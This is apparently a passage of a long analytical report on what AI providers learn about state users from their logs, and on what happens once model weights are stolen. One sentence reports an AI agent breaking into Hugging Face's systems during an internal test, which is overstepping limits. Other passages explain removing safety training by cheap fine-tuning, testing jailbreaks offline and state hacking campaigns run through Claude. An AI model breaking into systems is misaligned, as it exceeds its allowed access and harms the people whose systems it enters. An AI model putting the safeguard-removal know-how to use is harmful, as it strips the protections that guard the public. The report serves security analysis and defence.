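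Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, by coincidence the same day the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that existing directives stayed in force and that agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill. Without renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A state hacking team would qualify, but investigators might have to establish who is behind an account before they can read the records that would identify the user.

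Providers can also share information without an order. OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company give user data to governments or other companies if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law. The Stored Communications Act limits what a provider can voluntarily share with the US government, but makes exceptions for life-threatening emergencies and for protecting the provider's own rights or property.

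Anthropic went further in June 2026, while bringing Fable 5 back online, and promised to notify the US government promptly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and to share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. The promise covers findings and doesn't mention raw logs, but a finding that a group has been researching a particular ministry may be what the group wanted to hide. Forrester suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had become "adjacent concepts", noting that the 30-day retention period lines up with a White House framework for early access to new models. The matching number is weak evidence, since that framework concerns models before release, not customers' conversations.

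Governments could obtain much more than they are publicly known to have obtained. The warrant to OpenAI is public, and providers have published accounts of state users they found in their own logs. But the Section 702 court's orders are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI company has ever received a directive, and a foreign intelligence service has to plan as though one has.

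### Whether a user can hide requests from the provider

Ordinary encryption protects a request only on its way to the provider. Three techniques could in principle hide it from the provider as well.

Confidential computing is the most practical of them. The provider runs the model in a sealed part of a chip that encrypts its memory with keys held in the hardware. Before sending anything, the user's software requests a signed fingerprint of the program the chip is running, a step called remote attestation. If the fingerprint matches a version that outsiders have inspected, the user's software encrypts the request so that only the sealed program can open it. Apple has run some of its AI features on a similar principle since 2024. That year, engineers at Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, measured a slowdown of under 7% for most typical queries on Nvidia's H100 chips.

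However, the provider chooses the program, so it can seal a safeguard classifier in with the model and let the alerts out. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access to what users write. Appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult. For example, an update changes the program's fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the program again. A spy using this service would keep the wording of its requests from the provider's staff but could still trigger an alert. The provider would still see the account, the payment and the timing.

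Private information retrieval lets a user fetch a record from a database without the owner learning which one. Suppose two servers hold copies of the same four records, each a 0 or a 1, with the values 1, 0, 1, 1, and the user wants the third. The user picks a random set of records, perhaps the first and second, and asks one server whether that set contains an odd or even number of 1s. The user asks the other server the same question about the first, second and third. The first server returns odd and the second returns even, so the third record must be a 1. Each server sees only a random-looking set, so neither can tell which record the user wanted unless they share the queries. Single-server versions rely on encryption and generally need much more computing.

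IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services, started a programme called Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) in about 2011. It funded systems that would let one organisation search another's database without revealing the search. One of these, Blind Seer, built by a team from Columbia University and Bell Labs, could search 100 million records totalling 10 terabytes. Many searches took only 1.2 to 3 times as long as on an ordinary database, although the system leaked some information about search patterns. SPAR is good evidence that intelligence officials considered their queries worth hiding, but it reveals little about how much they would pay to hide them or whether any agency used the results.

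These methods don't work well for a language model, because the answer to a new question isn't already stored in a database. The provider would have to compute the answer without seeing the question. One way is to split every number in the request between servers. To multiply a secret 7 by a weight of 5, the user could send 100 to one server and −93 to another. The servers return 500 and −465, which add up to 35, and neither server receives the 7. Another way, homomorphic encryption, lets a single server do arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted throughout.

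Multiplying by a known weight takes little computation under the splitting method, but a language model also has steps other than simple multiplication and addition, which require the servers to exchange many messages. PUMA, a system that researchers at Ant Group published in 2023, splits the work among three servers and needed about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes almost 42 hours. The model's file would normally be about 14 gigabytes, while those of leading models are terabytes in size. Researchers have made encrypted computation faster since 2023, but it is probably still far too slow for everyday use of a leading model.

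Even a fast version would need the provider's cooperation, and a company that bans millions of accounts has little reason to answer strangers' questions if it cannot read them. A user acting alone can hide their identity more easily than their questions. They can buy access through a reseller, who may then read everything that passes through, or divide a project among several accounts so that none contains the whole plan. Anthropic cites misuse spread across accounts as one reason it stores the data.

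## What logged use has revealed about state users

OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators who search query logs for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases. OpenAI has done this since early 2024. The published cases are the best public evidence of what a government exposes when its staff use another country's AI model. Some of those staff typed in facts that a foreign intelligence service would normally have to work hard to learn.

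### Officials who edited their paperwork in ChatGPT

The most revealing user account belonged to someone OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user mainly asked ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party and sway opinion at home and abroad. Lyngaas writes in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the user treated ChatGPT like a diary.

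In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The six-part plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents and accusations that Takaichi leaned to the far right. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, from which OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report listed the campaign's hashtags, and OpenAI's investigators found one of them, an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", on several social media sites.

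The user's other reports covered much more than Japan. They described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics for pressuring dissidents. In one case, operators had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident who apparently lived in America. The user also reported experiments with Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Much of the work was going badly, according to the user. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them drew over 300 shares or comments.

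OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that the account "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

Office paperwork also appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI judged that the first belonged to the social media team of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. It also had ChatGPT edit work reports on its Facebook operations. These reports, which would presumably be useful to Facebook's security staff, described how the team thought Facebook detected fake accounts and how it planned to keep operating after removals.

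The second group drew cartoons about American tariffs and asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowds in Shanghai. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform on instruction. The vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not determine which institution the users worked for.

Russian operators also used ChatGPT to write internal reports. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT for these reports, which were written to an unknown superior, and that OpenAI mostly did not see the Russians using it to write campaign material.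 The reports described a research centre that the Russians appeared to control through an invented person. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's employees in Latin America apparently did not know whom they worked for.

An official who would never discuss a secret operation with a foreigner may not think of asking a model to proofread a status report as a disclosure. Officials write these reports to tell superiors who did what, to whom and with what result, so few documents would be more useful to an outsider.

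### Espionage carried out through Claude

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by operating other software. When people use one in an operation, the log records much of the operation itself, whereas a chatbot's log records what they asked about it.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic could therefore see the target list, the data Claude had sorted by intelligence value, and the notes Claude wrote for handovers between operators. Anthropic confirmed a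 handful of successful break-ins.

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it identified them and warning affected organisations. The group had been using Claude before it was detected, and Anthropic has not said for how long.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers many more state users. The most serious hacking case involves GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets Anthropic found consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic also matched the group to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who, according to the American and British governments, belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude at every stage of its work against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

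The group's requests showed what it wanted. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. It also targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A few targets didn't fit this pattern. For example, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. These targets may be the most informative, because the war in Ukraine gave no reason to expect them.

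Another group of accounts appeared to belong to a Chinese intelligence office that handles religious affairs. Its users compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The users gave Claude the office's internal templates, which had a space for each person's *zhuashou*, or "grab handle", something the state could use as leverage. One user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic said that many teams of analysts once did this work, and that a single office was now producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

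For most of these cases the companies have not disclosed how long the use lasted:

| User, as the company judged it | Length of use before the ban | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Person associated with Chinese law enforcement | At least two weeks; probably longer, since the user edited regular reports | February 2026 |
| Private Chinese company working for provincial governments | Not disclosed | June 2026 |
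| "Water army" users with public-security vocabulary | Not disclosed | June 2026 |
| GTG-1002, Chinese state-sponsored | Not disclosed before detection; up to ten days after it | November 2025 |
| GTG-20006, Russian state-aligned | At least several days | September 2026 |
| Chinese religious-affairs intelligence office | Not disclosed; monthly output suggests at least a month | September 2026 |

### Five kinds of disclosure

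What these users exposed falls into five kinds, each useful to a rival government in a different way.

| Kind | Examples from the logs | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | GTG-20006's drone makers and ministries; the religious leaders on file | Warn them |
| Methods | The police user's 100-odd tactics; the contractor's notes on Facebook | Recognise the next operation sooner |
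| Staffing | 300 operators in one Chinese province; a three-person team writing about microwave weapons | Estimate the size and cost of the effort |
| Priorities | A file telling Claude that its mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, with senior UAE officials as intended readers | Predict where effort will go next |
| Gaps in ability | A China-based operative messaging possible informants in Syria without knowing Arabic | Judge what the other side cannot yet do alone |

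A provider can see a user's priorities change in its logs. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. The change is a fair sign of what the researcher expected readers to care about, though a default setting in one researcher's software isn't a war plan.

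Gaps in ability are probably the hardest of the five to learn about in other ways, because organisations hide their weaknesses. They appear in logs because people ask for help with what they can't do. The operative, working online from China, was trying to recruit people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and checked the deception for mistakes in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. A weapons cell in northern Yemen, which Anthropic did not attribute to any government, test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic's logs therefore recorded the apparent failure and the engineers' best guesses about its cause.

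A single request for help is weak evidence that the user lacks a skill, though. A fluent speaker may ask for a translation to save time, and an expert may have a model check work that was already right. Repeated requests for the same kind of help over weeks are much stronger evidence.

### From ordinary requests to a likely intention

Some users reveal their purpose in what they ask the model to write. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, tasks that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

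More often an analyst has to infer the purpose. OpenAI's February report describes an example, called "Silver Lining Playbook", in which each request could have an innocent explanation. A few accounts asked where US federal offices were, which states had the most federal officials, and which websites economics and finance professionals used to look for work. They had ChatGPT draft emails from a firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting, inviting state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. One account asked how to install face-swapping software.

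The firm presented itself as based in Hong Kong, where people normally write in Traditional Chinese characters. The users wrote in Simplified characters, as people do on the mainland, and were mostly active during mainland office hours. This alone proves little about who they were, since a Hong Kong firm can employ mainland staff.

The choice of people to contact suggested an interest in government backgrounds. A consultancy has good reason to look for policy experts, but much less reason to want a ranking of states by their number of federal officials. The emails supported this suspicion. The senders flattered recipients about their public-sector experience, promised good pay while staying vague about the work, and tried to move the conversation quickly to a video call. Several governments had already warned officials that foreign intelligence services recruit this way, behind invented consulting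 firms.

The face-swapping request now looks different. The user specifically wanted the live feature, and an invented consultant needs a face for a video call.

A fraudster or a pushy but genuine consultancy might also send similar emails. OpenAI concluded only that the pattern indicated a possible intention to recruit, and it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails. A reasonable analyst would consider this enough to ban the accounts and warn the likely recipients, but not enough to accuse a particular agency. Without the other requests, the email drafts would have looked like no more than a slightly odd job offer.

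### How far to trust the published cases

These reports cover only users who were caught. Anthropic says that its cases aren't typical misuse and that it chose them for being notable and new. Some of the users might have carried on for much longer if outsiders hadn't alerted the companies. Meta tipped off OpenAI about an account, probably Russian, that was writing articles about African politics, and a group that investigates the Wagner mercenaries tipped off Anthropic about a Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic. Users who avoid detection are presumably more careful than those who were caught, so the published cases probably overstate how much a typical state user gives away.

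Anthropic came closer to a sample when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search appears in the report's section on biology, so we may learn little from it about police or spies. It does suggest that much of what state employees ask would be of little interest to an intelligence officer.

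Only the companies can see the accounts, so attribution depends on their judgement, and they are surer of some cases than others. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was Chinese and state-sponsored, but it had only low confidence that the operative who messaged people in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. The American research organisation MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, lists GTG-1002 more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" group.

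China has rejected both companies' accusations. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that it objected to the claim about GTG-1002, and Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called OpenAI's allegations groundless. These denials are weak evidence either way, since China would probably issue them whether or not the accusations were true.

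The companies also have their own interests. Both compete with Chinese developers. In its June report, OpenAI described one group that had attacked the construction of data centres, which OpenAI needs, and another that seemed connected to a network spreading false stories about ChatGPT's security. But OpenAI also rated the activity at the lowest of six levels of impact and admitted that it could not identify the second group's institution, and a company that wanted to exaggerate probably wouldn't have done either.

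The February case has the best outside support. The user described the plan against Takaichi before the hashtags appeared, so they can't have copied the idea from public posts. The user also described spreading a false report that a dissident, Jie Lijian, had died, and Voice of America had covered such a rumour in 2023. This is good evidence that the user had inside knowledge of real operations. It is weaker evidence for the 300 operators or the 100 tactics, because people who write status reports for their superiors have a strong incentive to make their unit look busy. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't prove or disprove all of the user's claims.

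Outsiders could check less of the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic named neither the victims nor the Chinese organisation, and its report included no internet addresses or malware samples that other security teams could compare with their own records. Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The September 2026 report is easier to check because Anthropic published technical indicators for many of the cases, and Microsoft had separately described part of GTG-20006's activity in July.

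The missing dates are a more serious gap, because a user who keeps access for a year before being banned may have got most of what they wanted. A few cases allow a rough estimate of how long the use lasted. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Moldovan news into articles for Russian media, and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted from December onwards. If the editor was already using Claude for the election stories, they used it for at least two months.

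### Why states kept using American models

OpenAI had been publishing these cases for more than two years when it caught the Russians in Latin America, so any intelligence service that followed the news knew it could be exposed. State users may have kept coming back because exposure did them little harm, or because they were careless.

Much of the evidence suggests that being exposed does state users little harm. China's hostility to Falun Gong and to exiled dissidents is well known, and in 2023 the US Justice Department publicly accused Chinese police officers of running online harassment campaigns like the ones in the February case. A leaked status report therefore adds detail to what the world already knew. The penalty is also mild, since the user loses an account, the company publishes a report that usually names no individual, and the ministry denies everything. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's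 head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*.

Some users also seem to have kept their most sensitive material away from American companies. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but not the surveillance. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario ran a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude. The Chinese police user described local models as part of the operations themselves and used ChatGPT to edit documents, but those documents described the operations in detail.

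Details like that one suggest that state users were careless. To avoid being blocked, Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. But they took hardly any precautions against Anthropic reading their conversations, in which they repeatedly named their institutions and jobs. A researcher on a national toxin programme did think about secrecy, and told Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports, but Anthropic could still work out from the conversations what kinds of toxin and virus were involved.

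Intelligent people can be careless with a foreign model because they get a better report in less time, while their agency suffers most of the harm if the foreign company reads their request. Employees everywhere paste material into chatbots against their employers' wishes. But carelessness can't explain every case. One Chinese state security bureau wrote up its Claude workflow as a staff manual, so somebody there had presumably considered using the model and decided that it was acceptable.

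We can't tell from the published cases how common carelessness is, because careless users are easier to catch. Suppose a provider has 100 state users, half careful and half careless, and it catches 40% of the careless ones but only 4% of the careful ones. It will publish 20 careless cases and 2 careful ones. A reader would conclude that about nine in ten state users are careless, when only half are.

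Neither explanation fits GTG-20006 very well. The group exposed live targets during a war, which is about the most damaging thing it could reveal, and it had automated too much of its work for this to have been one employee's slip. It more likely expected to gain more than it lost. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had already taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, which a ban could not recover.

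Other users took the risk without knowing it. Anthropic says that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person to what looked like Moonshot's Kimi model. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* lists this footage among the data that users had not agreed to share. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a Chinese police system, and from someone working with the data of a Russian defence agency, including live passwords for a government database. Any of these users may have chosen a Chinese provider to keep their data away from an American one.

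On balance, the better explanation for the propaganda and the surveillance of well-known targets is that being exposed would do the users little harm. Carelessness explains many of the details that users added unprompted. OpenAI said it could not determine why the operators in its June report had chosen American models.

Klein told Axios that some users who had been caught moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards and bans created too much friction. This suggests that inconvenience bothered them more than having their conversations read. But Klein could describe only the users Anthropic had noticed, because someone who left for fear of being read would have looked like any other customer who stopped logging in.

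## What changes once the weights are in someone else's hands

Every state user in the published cases depended on a company that could read their requests, change the model and close their account, but someone running a stolen copy does not. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of weight security, explained why a developer's defences stop mattering after a theft. Monitoring the API is irrelevant because the thief runs the model independently. Guardrails trained into the model remain in the stolen copy, but the thief can train them out. Nevo said that "there's almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing the model after that.

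### What the developer loses

A stolen copy runs without the provider's classifiers, query log or account bans. The developer can patch its own version but not the copy. The copy may also help a thief attack the original. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones. A thief would have an exact copy to study, and could try thousands of jailbreaks on it offline without losing an account. The thief could then try the few that worked on the provider's service, where they would still have to get past the classifiers.

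The model's trained refusals are the only protection that comes with the stolen file, and a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. The thief collects requests that the model would decline, pairs each with a helpful answer, and adjusts the weights until the model answers that way. The training only has to stop the model from declining, because the model already has the relevant knowledge.

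Someone who holds a model's weights can undo its safety training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one in which Lermen and colleagues did this to a Meta model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to undo a model's safety training. The leading models of 2026 are presumably much larger. If the cost rises in proportion to size, removing the refusals from a model 30 times as large would cost about $6,000, still a trivial sum for anyone able to steal it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that models can keep their full abilities after their safety training is removed.

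*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can also undo the safety training of closed models. Many providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and researchers compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that way with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a provider can inspect the training examples, withdraw the altered model or stop offering fine-tuning, and it has none of these options when someone fine-tunes a stolen copy of the weights.

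Removing dangerous material from the training data is one safeguard that survives theft fairly well, because the model never learns the material and the thief has to teach it the subject from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. It probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but a model that writes and debugs software well has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in it.

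### Why nobody can recall the file

The best-known attempt to contain leaked weights failed. In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Within days someone posted a link to the model on the message board 4chan, and it spread quickly, CyberScoop reported. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the project. The link led to a download over BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so there was no central server to shut down.

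Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice on 20 March to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders. This made the model harder to find on GitHub but did not remove the copies people had already saved.

In a letter to Meta that June, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that anyone could now use LLaMA "without monitoring or oversight". For example, they noted that when asked to write a note in which a scammer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. Meta could train a later model to refuse such requests, but it could not make people delete their copies of LLaMA.

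Nevo doesn't consider the leak a major security event, since Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. It is still good evidence that leaked weights are hard to recall, because Meta failed to do so even though the leak was public knowledge and many of the copies were in plain view. Takedowns help a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them a significant barrier to casual users, who may give up if a search finds nothing.

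A thief who keeps the copy secret doesn't need a website to host it, so the developer has no hosting company to send a takedown notice to. A foreign intelligence service would ignore a court order to delete the file. A court can punish a known thief within its jurisdiction who refuses such an order, but it can't confirm that every backup is gone.

### What the thief does not get

When the developer releases a better version, the thief has to break in again or keep using the old one. The thief also needs enough chips and skilled staff to run the copy, and will probably pay more per answer than a provider whose millions of customers keep its chips busy.

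The provider's tools are also separate from the weights. Claude Code, for example, is an application that lets Claude read a programmer's files, run commands and check the results. Without something similar, a stolen model can only write text. This is a fairly small obstacle, since competent programmers can build a substitute or sometimes get the original. Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code to the public in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

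Know-how is a more serious gap. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, divides the techniques that developers use to build and run models into three kinds. RAND notes that weights can reveal some of these techniques. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how much they reveal.

| Kind of know-how | Examples | What a thief could learn from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | The model's architecture; ways of cleaning data; training algorithms | Much of the architecture, but little about the data or the training |
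| After the main training | Training the model towards answers that people prefer | How the finished model behaves, but not how the developer got there |
| Running the model | Ways to make it faster; software that lets it work in steps | Very little |

Nevo cautions that someone who has the weights can't always work out even the full architecture. The weights also contain no record of the failed experiments, which a rival might pay a good deal to avoid repeating.

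RAND describes stolen weights as something the thief can use immediately, without doing any research, while stolen know-how lets the thief build new models. RAND's example of know-how is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

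The gains from such methods accumulate. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who takes the weights benefits from every improvement that went into that model, but has to discover or steal later ones.

Whether the weights or the training method is worth more depends on the thief. Using a training method requires chips, data and engineers, although a thief who lacks them could sell the method to someone who has them. A criminal group would therefore almost always prefer the weights. A government with its own AI industry might prefer the method, but would probably try to take both.

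### How a secret copy could be discovered

Investigators may find traces of the theft itself, such as records of who opened the weights or how much data left the network. These traces exist whatever the thief later does with the copy, but finding them can take a long time. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, intruders linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the intruders chose more than 200 of them to exploit further. They disguised their traffic as the software's own.

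Nevo says the intruders went undetected for about 14 months. The security firm FireEye then noticed suspicious activity, and once investigators knew what to look for, they found it in one network after another. But Nevo says it is still not fully known what the intruders copied. A developer could likewise know that someone had broken in without knowing whether they had copied the weights.

An informant could also expose a copy that the thief uses only offline. Nevo's calculation about a developer's own staff also applies to the thief's. Suppose 50 people know the secret and each has a 98% chance of keeping it. The chance that all of them do is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is about 95%. But an intelligence service vets its people carefully. It can also tell most of the model's users that its own engineers built the model, so far fewer than 50 people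 may know the truth.

A watermark in the weights can prove where a copy came from. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a forensic watermark that stores the exact time and place of origin, such as the data centre, in 128 bits hidden among the weights. A developer that found a stolen copy could use it to work out when and where the theft happened.

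In a simplified version with a single bit, a secret key selects 10,000 weights and gives each one a random plus or minus sign. The developer stores a 1 by nudging each weight slightly in the direction of its sign, or a 0 by nudging each the other way. To read the bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results. If the weights typically vary by 1 unit, their original values mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around 100 (the square root of 10,000) above or below zero. The nudges all count in the same direction. Brown and colleagues made each nudge six times the typical variation divided by the square root of the number of weights, which here is 0.06 units. Together the nudges shift the total by 600, which stands out clearly.

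Brown and colleagues put a watermark in one layer of a model, which took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the watermark's bits came out wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. They assumed that other layers would behave similarly and did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. A thief who expected one would presumably try, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes making such watermarks resistant to modification as an open problem.

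The developer also needs the file to read the mark. That is easy if the thief publishes or sells the weights. In 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online, and users guessed that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a watermarked version of an older model. If the employee had kept the file private, nobody else could have examined it.

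A developer can use a hidden trigger phrase to check for a stolen copy without having the copy's weights file. The developer trains the model to give a peculiar answer to a phrase that nobody would type by accident, and later tries the phrase on services that look suspicious. If a thief sells access to the copy under another name, the answer could reveal it, unless further training has erased the behaviour. The developer can't run this test if only the thief's own staff can use the copy.

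The last possibility is that the results of using the copy become visible. Some people in the industry have relied on this too much. According to The Washington Times (2024), a security official at an AI lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's had appeared in China. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that heard this while investigating security at the labs, was puzzled that the official expected thieves to show off what they had stolen.

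The official's reasoning works only if a thief would probably release a recognisable model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen the weights, and that one thief in ten would release such a model. If none has appeared, the chance of a theft falls to about 9%.

A model that resembles the original wouldn't prove theft either. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by querying them, which can make one model resemble another even if no weights were stolen. A series of break-ins through previously unknown flaws might suggest that someone is secretly using a copy, but hackers with API access could also carry them out.

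| Means of discovery | Thief publishes or sells the weights | Thief sells access only | Thief uses the copy offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of the theft | Works | Works | Works |
| Informant | Works | Works | Works |
| Watermark in the weights | Works | Only if someone obtains the file | Only if someone obtains the file |
| Hidden trigger phrase | Works | Works | Doesn't work |
| Visible results | Likely to raise suspicion | May raise suspicion | Weak, indirect clues |

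The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading developer's weights as of December 2025. A year later, the security reviews covered by ynet and others warned that a theft could happen but did not report one. LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through people who already had legitimate copies, and neither Meta nor Mistral had guarded its model closely.

This silence is only mild evidence that no theft has happened, because a successful secret theft would look the same from outside. Some incidents become public because they harm someone else. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to Lawfare, OpenAI revealed that its models had done it during an internal test. If someone copied a developer's weights, there might be no outside victim to report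 it.

### What a developer can do after discovering a theft

The developer needs to know what the thief could do with the copy, and it can test this because it has the same weights. It can strip the safeguards from its own copy, train it on harmful tasks and measure the result. OpenAI did something similar with its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A thief with more time or better data might get further than the developer's testers.

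The developer can then warn likely targets. A warning is most useful if the developer knows who the thief is, since a Russian intelligence service and a ransomware gang would attack different organisations. Even a general warning could lead a company to keep backups offline or divide its network into sections, so that an intruder who gets into one can't reach the others. But the thief may also learn from the warning that the developer knows about the theft, and might respond by using the copy before the targets have prepared.

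The most useful defense against hacking is probably to find and fix software flaws before the thief exploits them. The developer can use its own copy of the model to search widely used programs for flaws and report them. AI tools already do this kind of work. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a previously unknown flaw.

Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and a search with the model finds each one 80% of the time. A thief searching alone would expect to find eight. If the developer searches first, every user installs the fixes, and the two searches are independent, the thief should find only 1.6 on average. The thief still has an 83% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough for an attack. The real odds should be better for the defender, because two copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws. But many organisations take months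 to install a fix.

The developer can also give defenders more access to the model and to tools built on it. Anthropic set a precedent in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). After a theft, the developer has less reason to keep the model from hospitals and power companies, because at least one possible attacker already has it. It still has some reason, because most attackers would not have the model and every new user is another possible source of a leak.

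Not every danger has a fix of this kind. People's vulnerability to disease can't be patched, so if the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, governments and companies would have to rely on slower measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines.

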